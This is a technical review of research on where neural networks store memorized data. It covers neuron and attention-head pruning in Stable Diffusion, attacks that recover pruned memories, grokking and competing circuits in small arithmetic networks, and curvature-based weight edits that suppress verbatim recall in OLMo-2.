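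Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, developed a search for the value neurons behind each prompt. It relies on a quick test for memorization. With a memorized prompt, even the first denoising step is similar from one random start to the next, so NeMo compares the first steps from ten starts. It then computes for every neuron

z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the neuron's activation for the memorized prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts. NeMo switches off all neurons with a z-score beyond 5 in either direction. If the first steps are still too similar, it lowers the threshold by 0.25, adds the most active neurons of each layer, and tries again. Once the similarity is low enough, it switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then individually, and discards those that turn out not to matter.

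The final set had a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. For 28 verbatim prompts, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 for verbatim prompts, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. This comparison is stronger evidence than the count for mislabelled images, because it shows that the choice of neurons matters. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed even with 750 neurons off.

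Some neurons were involved in more than one picture, though. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Template prompts also tended to involve more neurons, with about a third involving 50 or more.

Hintersdorf and colleagues themselves say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. One of their comparisons supports this reading, since adding four random tokens to the prompt also lowered the similarity to 0.09 without any change to the model. The picture was still in the network, so a fall in similarity for one prompt cannot show that switching off neurons has removed it.

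They searched only the value layers because switching off neurons elsewhere had not helped. When they switched off a random half of the neurons in a convolutional layer, the model generally still copied the training pictures, though with lower quality, and sometimes failed to generate an image. The convolutional layers could still store the pictures. If many neurons there hold overlapping information about a picture, the model could still reproduce it after losing half the neurons in one layer.

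### Getting the pictures back

A year later, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures were still in the pruned model. Hintersdorf and Struppek, who had led the work on NeMo, also took part in this study. The study's method leaves the model's weights alone and changes the text embedding, starting from that of the original prompt. At each of 50 steps, it adds noise to the memorized picture, measures the model's error in removing the noise, and adjusts the embedding by gradient descent to reduce that error.

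Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two methods, NeMo and Wanda. In certain feed-forward layers, Wanda removes the 1% of weights that contribute most to activations on memorized prompts. They counted a picture as recovered if at least one of ten generated images was a copy of it. The table gives their results for verbatim prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Model | Recovered with original prompt | Recovered with optimized embedding |
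|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda, 1% of weights removed | 0% | 72% |
| After Wanda, 10% of weights removed | 0% | 1% |
| After fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 2% |
| Unchanged model, pictures it had not memorized | 0% | 0–2% |

After NeMo was applied, a single step of optimizing the embedding recovered 73% of the pictures. Fifty steps recovered 99%, even when the embedding started at a random point rather than near the original prompt.

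A carefully chosen embedding can make the model draw anything, since an embedding has 59,136 numbers and the compressed form in which the model handles a picture has only 16,384. After 1,000 steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues obtained near-perfect copies of all 100 pictures they had taken from a different dataset. Their argument therefore depends on speed. Memorized pictures usually appeared within about ten steps, while pictures the model had generated itself took about 200 and other pictures took around 500. At 50 steps, the results for memorized pictures and the rest still differ widely.

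It might also be easier to get a model to produce memorized pictures for reasons unrelated to memory, such as simple layouts, but results from the fine-tuned model make this unlikely. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained all its weights to produce similar but different pictures when given optimized embeddings. The same 50 steps then recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures. This control is imperfect because the training targeted this attack, but it shows that the pictures are not easy to produce with every model. NeMo therefore probably leaves most of the stored information in place.

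Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched automatically for text prompts that would bring the memorized pictures back after pruning, and found none. Such prompts may still exist, because searching over words is harder than adjusting numbers continuously. But the known way around NeMo requires access to the model's weights, so the pruning may work well against someone who can only type prompts.

### How far the evidence against locality goes

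Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude more broadly that memorization in these models is not local. They optimized 100 embeddings, each from a random start, to reproduce one memorized picture. All 100 succeeded but remained scattered across the embedding space. With the starting noise held fixed, the activations from these embeddings differed about as much as those from prompts for 100 different memorized pictures.

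The pruning methods also chose different weights for different embeddings of the same picture. Wanda's choices for two embeddings typically overlapped by less than 60%. NeMo's overlap was above 80% in most layers, but NeMo often selected no neurons in those layers, and Kowalczuk and colleagues counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, the overlap was about 60%. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran NeMo again on each new embedding and pruned the additional neurons it found, but after five rounds, further new embeddings still recovered at least 99% of the pictures.

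These results are strong evidence against a fixed set of trigger neurons, but weaker evidence that the picture itself isn't stored in a particular place. Many different inputs could lead to the same stored content, in which case activations would differ near the input and become more alike later. Kowalczuk and colleagues did find large differences throughout the denoising network, but they analyzed a single picture at the first denoising step, when it has hardly begun to form. Comparing later steps for many pictures would better test whether activations from different inputs become more alike.

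The successful removals do not settle the matter either. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda worked, but it severely damaged image quality, particularly for reworded versions of the memorized prompts. Those weights evidently also helped the model draw the people and objects in the pictures. Fine-tuning avoided this damage, and Kowalczuk and colleagues take its success to mean that removal has to involve the whole model. But fine-tuning changes every weight it is allowed to change, whether or not that weight held anything about the picture. Their attempt to fine-tune with small add-on matrices instead of the full weights failed, which fits their conclusion better.

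Pruning also failed in Stable Diffusion v2.0. Optimized embeddings recovered all 32 clearly memorized pictures after pruning with NeMo and 53% of them after pruning with Wanda.

### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, returned to a local account, with heads in place of neurons. Stable Diffusion normally runs each denoising step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. For every cross-attention head, Lian and colleagues compare the two attention maps, which record how much each part of the picture takes from each token:

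S = 1 − cos(A_prompt, A_empty)

A score near 0 means that the prompt hardly changes where the head takes its information from. For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers had unusually high scores, while the scores for other prompts were more even.

Lian and colleagues tested whether these heads matter by weakening three heads in each of the first four layers. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads reduced copying most, weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Their final method removes only part of a head's output instead of switching the head off. The part removed lies in the direction of the difference between the head's outputs with and without the prompt.

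Applying this to the first four layers lowered the average similarity to the training pictures from 0.51 to 0.16 over all 500 prompts, and from 0.79 to 0.20 for the verbatim ones. Applying it to the other twelve layers instead lowered the overall average to 0.22 and made the pictures match their prompts much less well. The early layers are the better place to intervene, but the copying also depends on information in the later ones. Lian and colleagues suggest that the early heads determine the subject and layout, and that later layers fill in the rest. If so, the heads are a bottleneck in retrieving the stored picture, much like the neurons that NeMo finds.

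The two methods point to similar places. The selected heads contained 61.4% of the neurons NeMo identified, or 77.1% counting only the first four layers. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads in each of these layers, so three heads chosen at random would contain about 37.5% of a layer's neurons. The agreement is well above chance but weaker than the raw figures suggest, and three out of eight heads is a lot to call "a few".

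Lian and colleagues measured copying with the original prompts, so their results don't show whether an optimized embedding would make the model copy the pictures again. Their method selects heads separately for each prompt, which might help it catch new triggers that a fixed set of pruned neurons misses. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can turn it off.

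## The view that memorizing and generalizing are done by separate circuits

Some researchers hold that a network memorizes with one set of circuits and generalizes with another. The best evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where the general rule is known and researchers have worked out how the network computes it. In one such network, removing some neurons destroyed the memorized answers, and removing others destroyed the ability to generalize. But in deeper networks, memorized wrong answers partly depend on the same steps that produce correct ones.

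### Grokking

Much of this work began with a phenomenon called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of arithmetic problems and found that accuracy on held-out problems could rise from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training data. The standard example is addition modulo 113, which adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

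The delay alone doesn't show that a general circuit replaced a memorizing one; to find out whether there are two circuits, one has to look inside the network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which has no neurons or layers to divide into circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. Some explanations also don't involve two circuits. In one, which *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarizes, the network first fits the training data with its initial features, and generalizes once training has changed those features enough. The same paper notes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

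### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out what their transformer computes after grokking. It treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. Write w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is called the frequency. The computation then has three steps:

1. The embedding, which gives each token its initial vector, represents the two numbers a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
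2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is not enough in practice, because with k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

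These five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of them from the output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The trained network therefore relies almost entirely on this algorithm.

The algorithm is spread across most of the network's feed-forward neurons, with 433 of the 512 closely following a single frequency. An engineer could separate this circuit from the rest of the computation by frequency, but could hardly do so by choosing neurons.

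### Two solutions in the same network

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could use two measures to test how much each earlier version of the network relied on it. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it is low if the general algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those frequencies are removed. A memorized table of answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this removal, so a low excluded loss suggests that the network can still answer from memory.

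| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes, but the network's answers to the training sums come to depend on the key frequencies. The network has both the memorized and the general solution, and the balance between them shifts gradually. Performance on new sums improves suddenly only in the cleanup phase, when the general algorithm is already in place. Until then, the memorizing components add misleading scores on sums that the network hasn't seen.

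These measures rely on the key frequencies, which are known only after training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) avoid this problem for tasks based on mathematical groups, such as modular addition, by computing from the task alone which directions the network will end up using. A network restricted to these directions generalized after 150 training steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training set. A network therefore does not have to memorize its training data before it generalizes.

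A second weakness is that the excluded loss treats everything outside the five frequencies as memorization and does not show how the network recalls any particular sum. The trigonometric algorithm is known in detail, but in later work on the same task, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) say that they do not understand the memorizing algorithm. They define its contribution as whatever the trigonometric algorithm leaves unexplained.

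### Why the general circuit wins

Varma and colleagues explain the switch by the cost of weights. Networks that grok usually train with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it can strongly favour the right answers with a small norm. The general circuit already gets every new sum right, so its norm doesn't need to grow with the training set. The memorizing circuit has to store each additional sum, so its norm should grow.

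As an invented example, suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 300, and the memorizing circuit needs 0.3 per training sum to do equally well. With 500 sums, the memorizing circuit needs 150, which is less than the general circuit needs. With 3,000 sums, it needs 900, and training can reduce the total loss by moving weight to the general circuit. The two circuits need the same squared norm at 1,000 sums, the critical dataset size. α does not affect this size because it multiplies both squared norms.

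The delay occurs only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. Otherwise, the network would generalize from the start. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two fixed answer tables, only one of which was correct on new inputs. Grokking occurred when the correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn, but not when it was less efficient or when training strengthened both tables equally fast.

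They then tested the assumption about efficiency in real networks. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on completely random labels. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same output scores, whereas networks that used the trigonometric algorithm did not. The results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

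The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported:

- In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized trains further on a small part of its data and loses the ability again. Accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero once the subset was small enough. The size at which this happened was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted.
- In semi-grokking, the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends with middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did this, including one that reached 83%.

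Ungrokking is the more impressive result, because the network saw no new examples and most theories of grokking don't predict it. However, the critical size is less well defined than the theory suggests. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while previously grokked networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified. They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, so some other pressure must sometimes favour the general circuit.

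Although the theory describes two circuits, it doesn't establish that they are in different places. It concerns how much weight each solution needs, and the two solutions could still share neurons. The example above adds the two amounts as if the solutions used separate weights, but neither ungrokking nor semi-grokking tests whether they do.

### Evidence for separate neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, searched a network's neurons for the general solution. In their task, sparse parity, the network receives 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them without being told which three. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. At each point in training, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, until removing more would have changed a prediction.

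After grokking, six or eight neurons were enough, depending on the run, compared with orders of magnitude more before it. These neurons did little while the network was fitting its training data, but then their weights grew rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a sparse and a dense subnetwork. The sizes match those of networks they constructed by hand, which compute the product of three such numbers with exactly six or eight neurons.

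Whether the dense subnetwork memorizes is less clear. In a related experiment on addition, Merrill and colleagues found that before grokking, a transformer already got some sums right that weren't in its training data. The share it got right matched the share it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the swapped sum from training. They conclude that the early network is not strictly memorizing.

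A circuit can also shrink without discarding any memorized content. *MINAR* (2026) studied networks that learn algorithms such as Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. The large circuit that appeared early in training already generalized, and its extra parameters were necessary. A penalty on the weights later made the circuit smaller. A shift from a dense to a sparse network is therefore weak evidence of two separate mechanisms unless one also knows what the dense part did.

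Networks that grok are also of limited use here because they largely stop memorizing. To compare memorizing and generalizing in a finished network, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on half of the 9,409 possible sums in addition modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, which no rule could produce. Without weight decay, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned nearly all the random answers and still got nearly all new sums right.

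Doshi and colleagues sorted the neurons by how periodic their weights were, because the general solution consists of waves. They split each neuron's weights into Fourier components u₁, u₂, … (the waves that add up to them) and computed

IPR = Σ|uᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|uᵢ|²)²

This score, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if all the strength lies in one component and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over 97. The scores in the trained network formed two groups, one high and one low.

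They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the randomly labelled sums fell steadily, while accuracy on new sums and on correctly labelled training sums stayed high. Starting with the most periodic neurons had the opposite effect. This is the clearest evidence for separate circuits, because each ability survived the loss of the neurons behind the other. Removing neurons in only the first order would not have ruled out that memorization is simply more fragile than generalization.

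In the second half of the experiment, the network without its periodic neurons also lost many of its correctly labelled training sums. It had apparently memorized mainly the exceptions and relied on the rule for everything else. However, these results are about groups of neurons. A steady decline doesn't show whether each random answer depended on a few neurons or many, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to remove a single random answer.

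### Wrong answers that depend on the right ones

*Reason to Rote*, by Du, Mondorf and colleagues, is the main evidence against separate circuits. It also uses wrong answers, but its models are transformers with four or eight layers, and only 5% of the training answers are changed in the main experiments. One task is adding four-digit numbers. The other is answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen.

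These models generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking. Early in training, the addition model gave the correct answer even for sums that had wrong answers in its training data. It learned the wrong answers only later, and traces of the correct ones remained. Du and colleagues applied the model's output step to the residual stream at earlier layers to see what it would answer if it stopped there. For the mislabelled sums, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. They found the same order in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained from scratch on the addition task.

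This shows that both answers are present, but not that the model uses one to reach the other. To test that, Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the residual stream, and removed other directions as a control. A model that had memorized the wrong answer to the whole question would not need the information about Drew. Yet removing it substantially lowered the probability of the memorized answer, though less than it lowered that of correct answers to new questions.

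They also traced the connections that mattered for each kind of answer, and found that the circuit for memorized answers often contained the circuit for correct ones. This is weaker and less specific evidence than the removal of Drew, because any answer requires the model to read the question and produce a name or a digit, so the circuits would overlap somewhat even if the memories themselves were separate.

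A single neuron shows how memorizing can build on arithmetic. The model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. In an earlier version of the model, the neuron with the most influence on this memory was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept this pattern later, except that its activation for this problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such small deviations outlier heuristics. When they copied the feed-forward activations of the earlier model into the later one, the memorized answers got much worse, but the answers to new sums hardly changed.

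Switching this neuron off would therefore remove part of the arithmetic along with the memory, while undoing the deviation would mostly affect the memory. But undoing it in this way requires a copy of the model from before it memorized anything, and such a copy is rarely available for text in a real training set.

The difference from Doshi and colleagues' result may come from the shape of the networks. Their network has one hidden layer, so a memorizing neuron can't build on a partial answer from other neurons. In a transformer with several layers, the later layers receive the output of the earlier ones, and adjusting a nearly finished answer may take a smaller change than building a separate path from question to answer. The share of wrong answers also differed, at 35% against 5%, and a network with more exceptions to learn might use more neurons for them. Repeating the two-way pruning in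 networks of increasing depth, with the same share of wrong answers, would help separate these explanations.

### Steering language models between recall and computation

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite for language models. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, on tasks where a memorized response competes with a computed one.

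In the first task, a short text implies that Vicky's colour is crimson, but the training data has linked Vicky to another colour, such as red. In the second, the model must add four numbers, unless the third and fourth are one of ten particular pairs, in which case it must give a meaningless code. The researchers stopped training while the models still gave both memorized and generalized answers. They then looked for pairs of almost identical prompts on which a model behaved differently, such as the same sum with its first two numbers swapped.

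For each neuron, they computed the average difference in activation between the two behaviours. The differences were small in early layers and larger in later ones. They then shifted the neurons most strongly correlated with the behaviour:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + α · sign(ρᵢ) · |dᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation, dᵢ is the average difference, ρᵢ is the correlation with the desired behaviour, and α sets the size of the shift. The table shows how often the shift changed the response in the intended direction.

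| Model | Task | From recall to computation | From computation to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2 | Sums | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Sums | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The same neurons also worked after the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA again with a different random seed. Results across tasks were mixed. Neurons chosen on sums switched the model from recall to computation in 65.9% of colour questions, but neurons chosen on colours did so in only 15.4% of sums. This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with a general set of memorizing neurons.

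Shifting randomly chosen neurons produced neither behaviour in any response. The shifts evidently disrupted the model, so this control doesn't show what a harmless change of similar size would do.

A more basic problem is that steering does not locate a memory. If a model is about to produce a code instead of a number, its late activations will differ for that reason alone, and pushing them towards the pattern for numbers can change the response regardless of where in the network the code was learned. In the LLaMA experiment, fine-tuning changed only small matrices added to the original weights, so the link between a pair of numbers and its code can only be in those matrices. But Huang, Fu and colleagues found the large differences in activation mostly in the outputs of the original weights. They infer that the distinction between the two behaviours already existed in the original model.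 A general tendency to recall or compute may have existed there, but the codes cannot have. The method finds neurons that can bring about a response, but training may not have changed those neurons.

The study also uses "memorization" to mean more than the recall of single training examples. The ten pairs appeared with many different first and second numbers, so the model learned ten small rules that apply to new sums. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) defines memorization even more broadly, as poor generalization in reasoning. Both studies concern how a model arrives at its answer rather than where it stores a given text.

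### What carries over to large models

The arithmetic experiments depend on knowing the general solution. Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires a list of key frequencies, and the pruning test requires a measure of which neurons implement the rule. A large language model has no single rule for predicting the next word, so researchers cannot apply these tests to it directly. Nanda and colleagues say their measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work.

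The theory of competing circuits faces a similar difficulty. Varma and colleagues point out that it relies on a gap in efficiency between two groups of circuits: memorizing circuits, which are learned quickly but need large weights, and generalizing circuits, which are learned slowly but need smaller ones. But in language they expect many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of efficiencies. Some of these will be partly general, like the early addition network that could swap two numbers but not yet add them.

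Competition occurs in language models too, but it need not involve memorized examples. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small model on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she". On names it had not been tested on before, it did so 94% of the time after 925 training steps and almost never after 3,500, although the training data had not changed. A general preference for "he", which is more common in the text, had replaced the rule of matching the pronoun to the name. The same rise and fall appeared in the smallest Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. This resembles ungrokking, except that another general pattern, rather than memorized sentences, replaced the rule.

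Other studies suggest that memorized and general knowledge work together. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers trained to combine facts to answer questions used the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. It concludes that grokking integrates memorized facts into circuits that already exist, but it tested models that share weights between layers, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a language model that had first memorized one set of facts by rote became better at combining them with others, and its accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.36. If a general circuit takes memorized facts as its input, the facts may still be stored separately, but removing the circuit would make them harder to use.

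Depth is probably the best guide to which findings will transfer to large language models. These models have dozens of layers, so they resemble the transformers in *Reason to Rote* more than a network with one hidden layer, and their memories probably build on general computation. However, recall and general prediction are harder to tell apart in memorized prose than in memorized wrong sums, because a memorized sentence usually follows the rules of the language. A wrong sum contradicts the rule, so researchers can tell the memorized answer from the computed one at every layer.

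## The view that memorization occupies its own directions in weight space

Deleting certain directions from a language model's weights stops nearly all exact recall of memorized passages and makes its ordinary predictions moderately worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* and took it as evidence that memorizing and generalizing use different directions. But the deletion also made the model much worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts, so these directions hold more than memorized text.

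A direction in weight space is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights. Two computations can use different directions even if they share neurons. Similarly, the general algorithm in the addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed ran through most of the feed-forward neurons but used only five frequencies. In a weight matrix, the simplest direction is a product u vᵀ, which responds to inputs along the vector v and produces outputs along u. Switching off a neuron is the special case in which v picks out only that neuron.

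### Curvature, Fisher information and K-FAC

At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, and moving the weights a distance α in some direction raises the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ κ α²

where κ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises, in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 1 if κ is 200, and by only 0.01 if κ is 2. Researchers call the first direction sharp and the second flat.

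The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to each other whose effects on the loss add up, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. However, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a single 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix it has a trillion entries. Some eigenvalues can also be negative, which complicates ranking the directions by curvature.

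Researchers therefore often use the Fisher information matrix instead:

F = average of s sᵀ, with s = gradient of log p(y | x)

Here x is an input, y is an output drawn at random from the model's own predictions, and p is the probability the model gives y. F measures how much a small change in the weights alters the predictions, whether or not they are correct, so computing it requires no labels. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that, for the loss function classifiers and language models normally use, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard substitute for the Hessian. The eigenvalues of F are never negative.

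F is as large as the Hessian, so it needs a further approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Take a weight matrix with input a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the weights is then g aᵀ. K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that a and g vary independently, so it only needs two averages:

A = average of a aᵀ

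G = average of g gᵀ

These are covariance matrices (without subtracting the mean). For the 1,000-by-1,000 example, they have two million entries in total instead of a trillion. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the curvature along u vᵀ is approximately λμ. This direction is therefore sharp when inputs are often large along v and the predictions are sensitive to changes in the output along u. The independence assumption makes these products inexact, and a refinement called EK-FAC re-estimates them with another pass over the data.

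### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In an earlier paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy linked memorization to high curvature. They proposed measuring how far a network has memorized a training image by the curvature of the loss around that image, and checked this measure against Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. They varied the image rather than the weights, but the intuition is the same for both. A network that recognizes one exact picture depends on fine details, so a slight change to either the image or the weights makes it fail.

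This suggests looking for memories in the sharpest directions, yet Merullo and colleagues delete the flattest. The two findings are compatible because they measure sharpness differently, one using the loss on a single example and the other using the average loss over many. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples. A shared direction with curvature 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1. A private direction with curvature 500 on one example and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 500/10,000 = 0.05, one-twentieth that of the shared direction.

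Bernstein and colleagues write that averaging dilutes such private directions by a factor of roughly the number of examples. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel in the average, but dilution is a better description because contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative.

But dilution affects rarely used skills too. If five of the 10,000 examples require a skill, and the direction it depends on has curvature 100 on each of those five, its average curvature is also 0.05. Low average curvature means that few of the examples depend on a direction, whether they use it for memorized content or for a rare skill.

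Curvature can also be a poor guide to how strongly a model has memorized a single example. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured curvature around the training images of several image generators. Average curvature rose as the models began to copy their training data, but once copying was heavy, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

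### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues apply the following steps to one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary training text and compute the two covariance matrices A and G.
2. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of A with their eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, and the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of G with their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …
3. Rewrite W in terms of these vectors. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ is the strength with which W turns an input along vⱼ into an output along uᵢ.
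4. Rank all pairs by the product λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total.
5. Set the other coefficients to zero and reassemble the matrix.

For a two-by-two matrix, suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G, and 3 and 1 for A. The products are:

| | v₁ (μ = 3) | v₂ (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ (λ = 4) | 12 | 4 |
| u₂ (λ = 1) | 3 | 1 |

They add up to 20. To keep 90% of the total, one needs at least 18, so the edit keeps 12, 4 and 3 and deletes only the last pair. To keep 60%, the first pair is enough. If the coefficients of W are

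C = [2 1; 1 5]

with the semicolon separating the rows, the 90% edit gives [2 1; 1 0] and the 60% edit gives [2 0; 0 0].

In both cases, the edit deletes the 5, which is the largest coefficient. By the quadratic formula above, this raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 5² = 12.5, whereas deleting the coefficients with products 4 and 3 would raise it by only 2 and 1.5. The edit ranks directions by how much the loss on the sampled text depends on them per unit of weight, and ignores the size of their coefficients. It is therefore not simply the way to compress the matrix that raises the loss least.

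Ranking directions by curvature also gives no natural cutoff between general and memorizing ones. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed the full Hessian of small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights. About 23 directions carried almost all the curvature, but the remaining eigenvalues declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between sharp and flat directions. If larger models are similar, researchers have to choose the cutoff themselves.

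### Results on OLMo-2

The main test used the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues computed A and G from about 20 million tokens. They then edited two of the three feed-forward weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 (of 32), keeping 60% of the curvature.

They tested recall on memorized passages from the training data, each split into a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, and on historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They tuned the methods on half of the memorized passages and tested on the other half. They used none of the quotations for tuning. The comparison method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask that switches off individual weights to suppress a given list of passages.

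| Model | Exact recall, training text | Exact recall, unseen quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. All three methods did similar damage by this measure, but the trained mask left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit worked on the quotations without a list of passages to suppress, which suggests that memorized texts of different kinds have something in common in the weights. However, the trained mask better preserved the model's ranking of likely next tokens, scoring 0.97 against 0.91 for the curvature edit, where 1 means no change.

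Measuring exact recall overstates how much the edit removed, because a single wrong token counts as a failure. Given the beginning of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", where only "London" is wrong. For 23.8% of the unseen quotations, the output still matched at least three-quarters of the tokens. Shifting the position of the prompts also recovered some text, raising the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and expect that further training could make memorized data resurface.

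Memorized text and other text both use the flattest and the sharpest directions, but to different degrees. In layer 22, activations from memorized text were 23.1% stronger than those from other text along the flattest half of the directions. Along the sharpest tenth, activations from other text were 26% stronger.

### How much the curvature adds

Singular-value truncation is a simpler method that uses no data. It splits a weight matrix into components ordered by strength and removes the weakest. For the two-by-two matrix above, keeping only the strongest component would preserve nearly all of the 5 that the curvature edit deletes.

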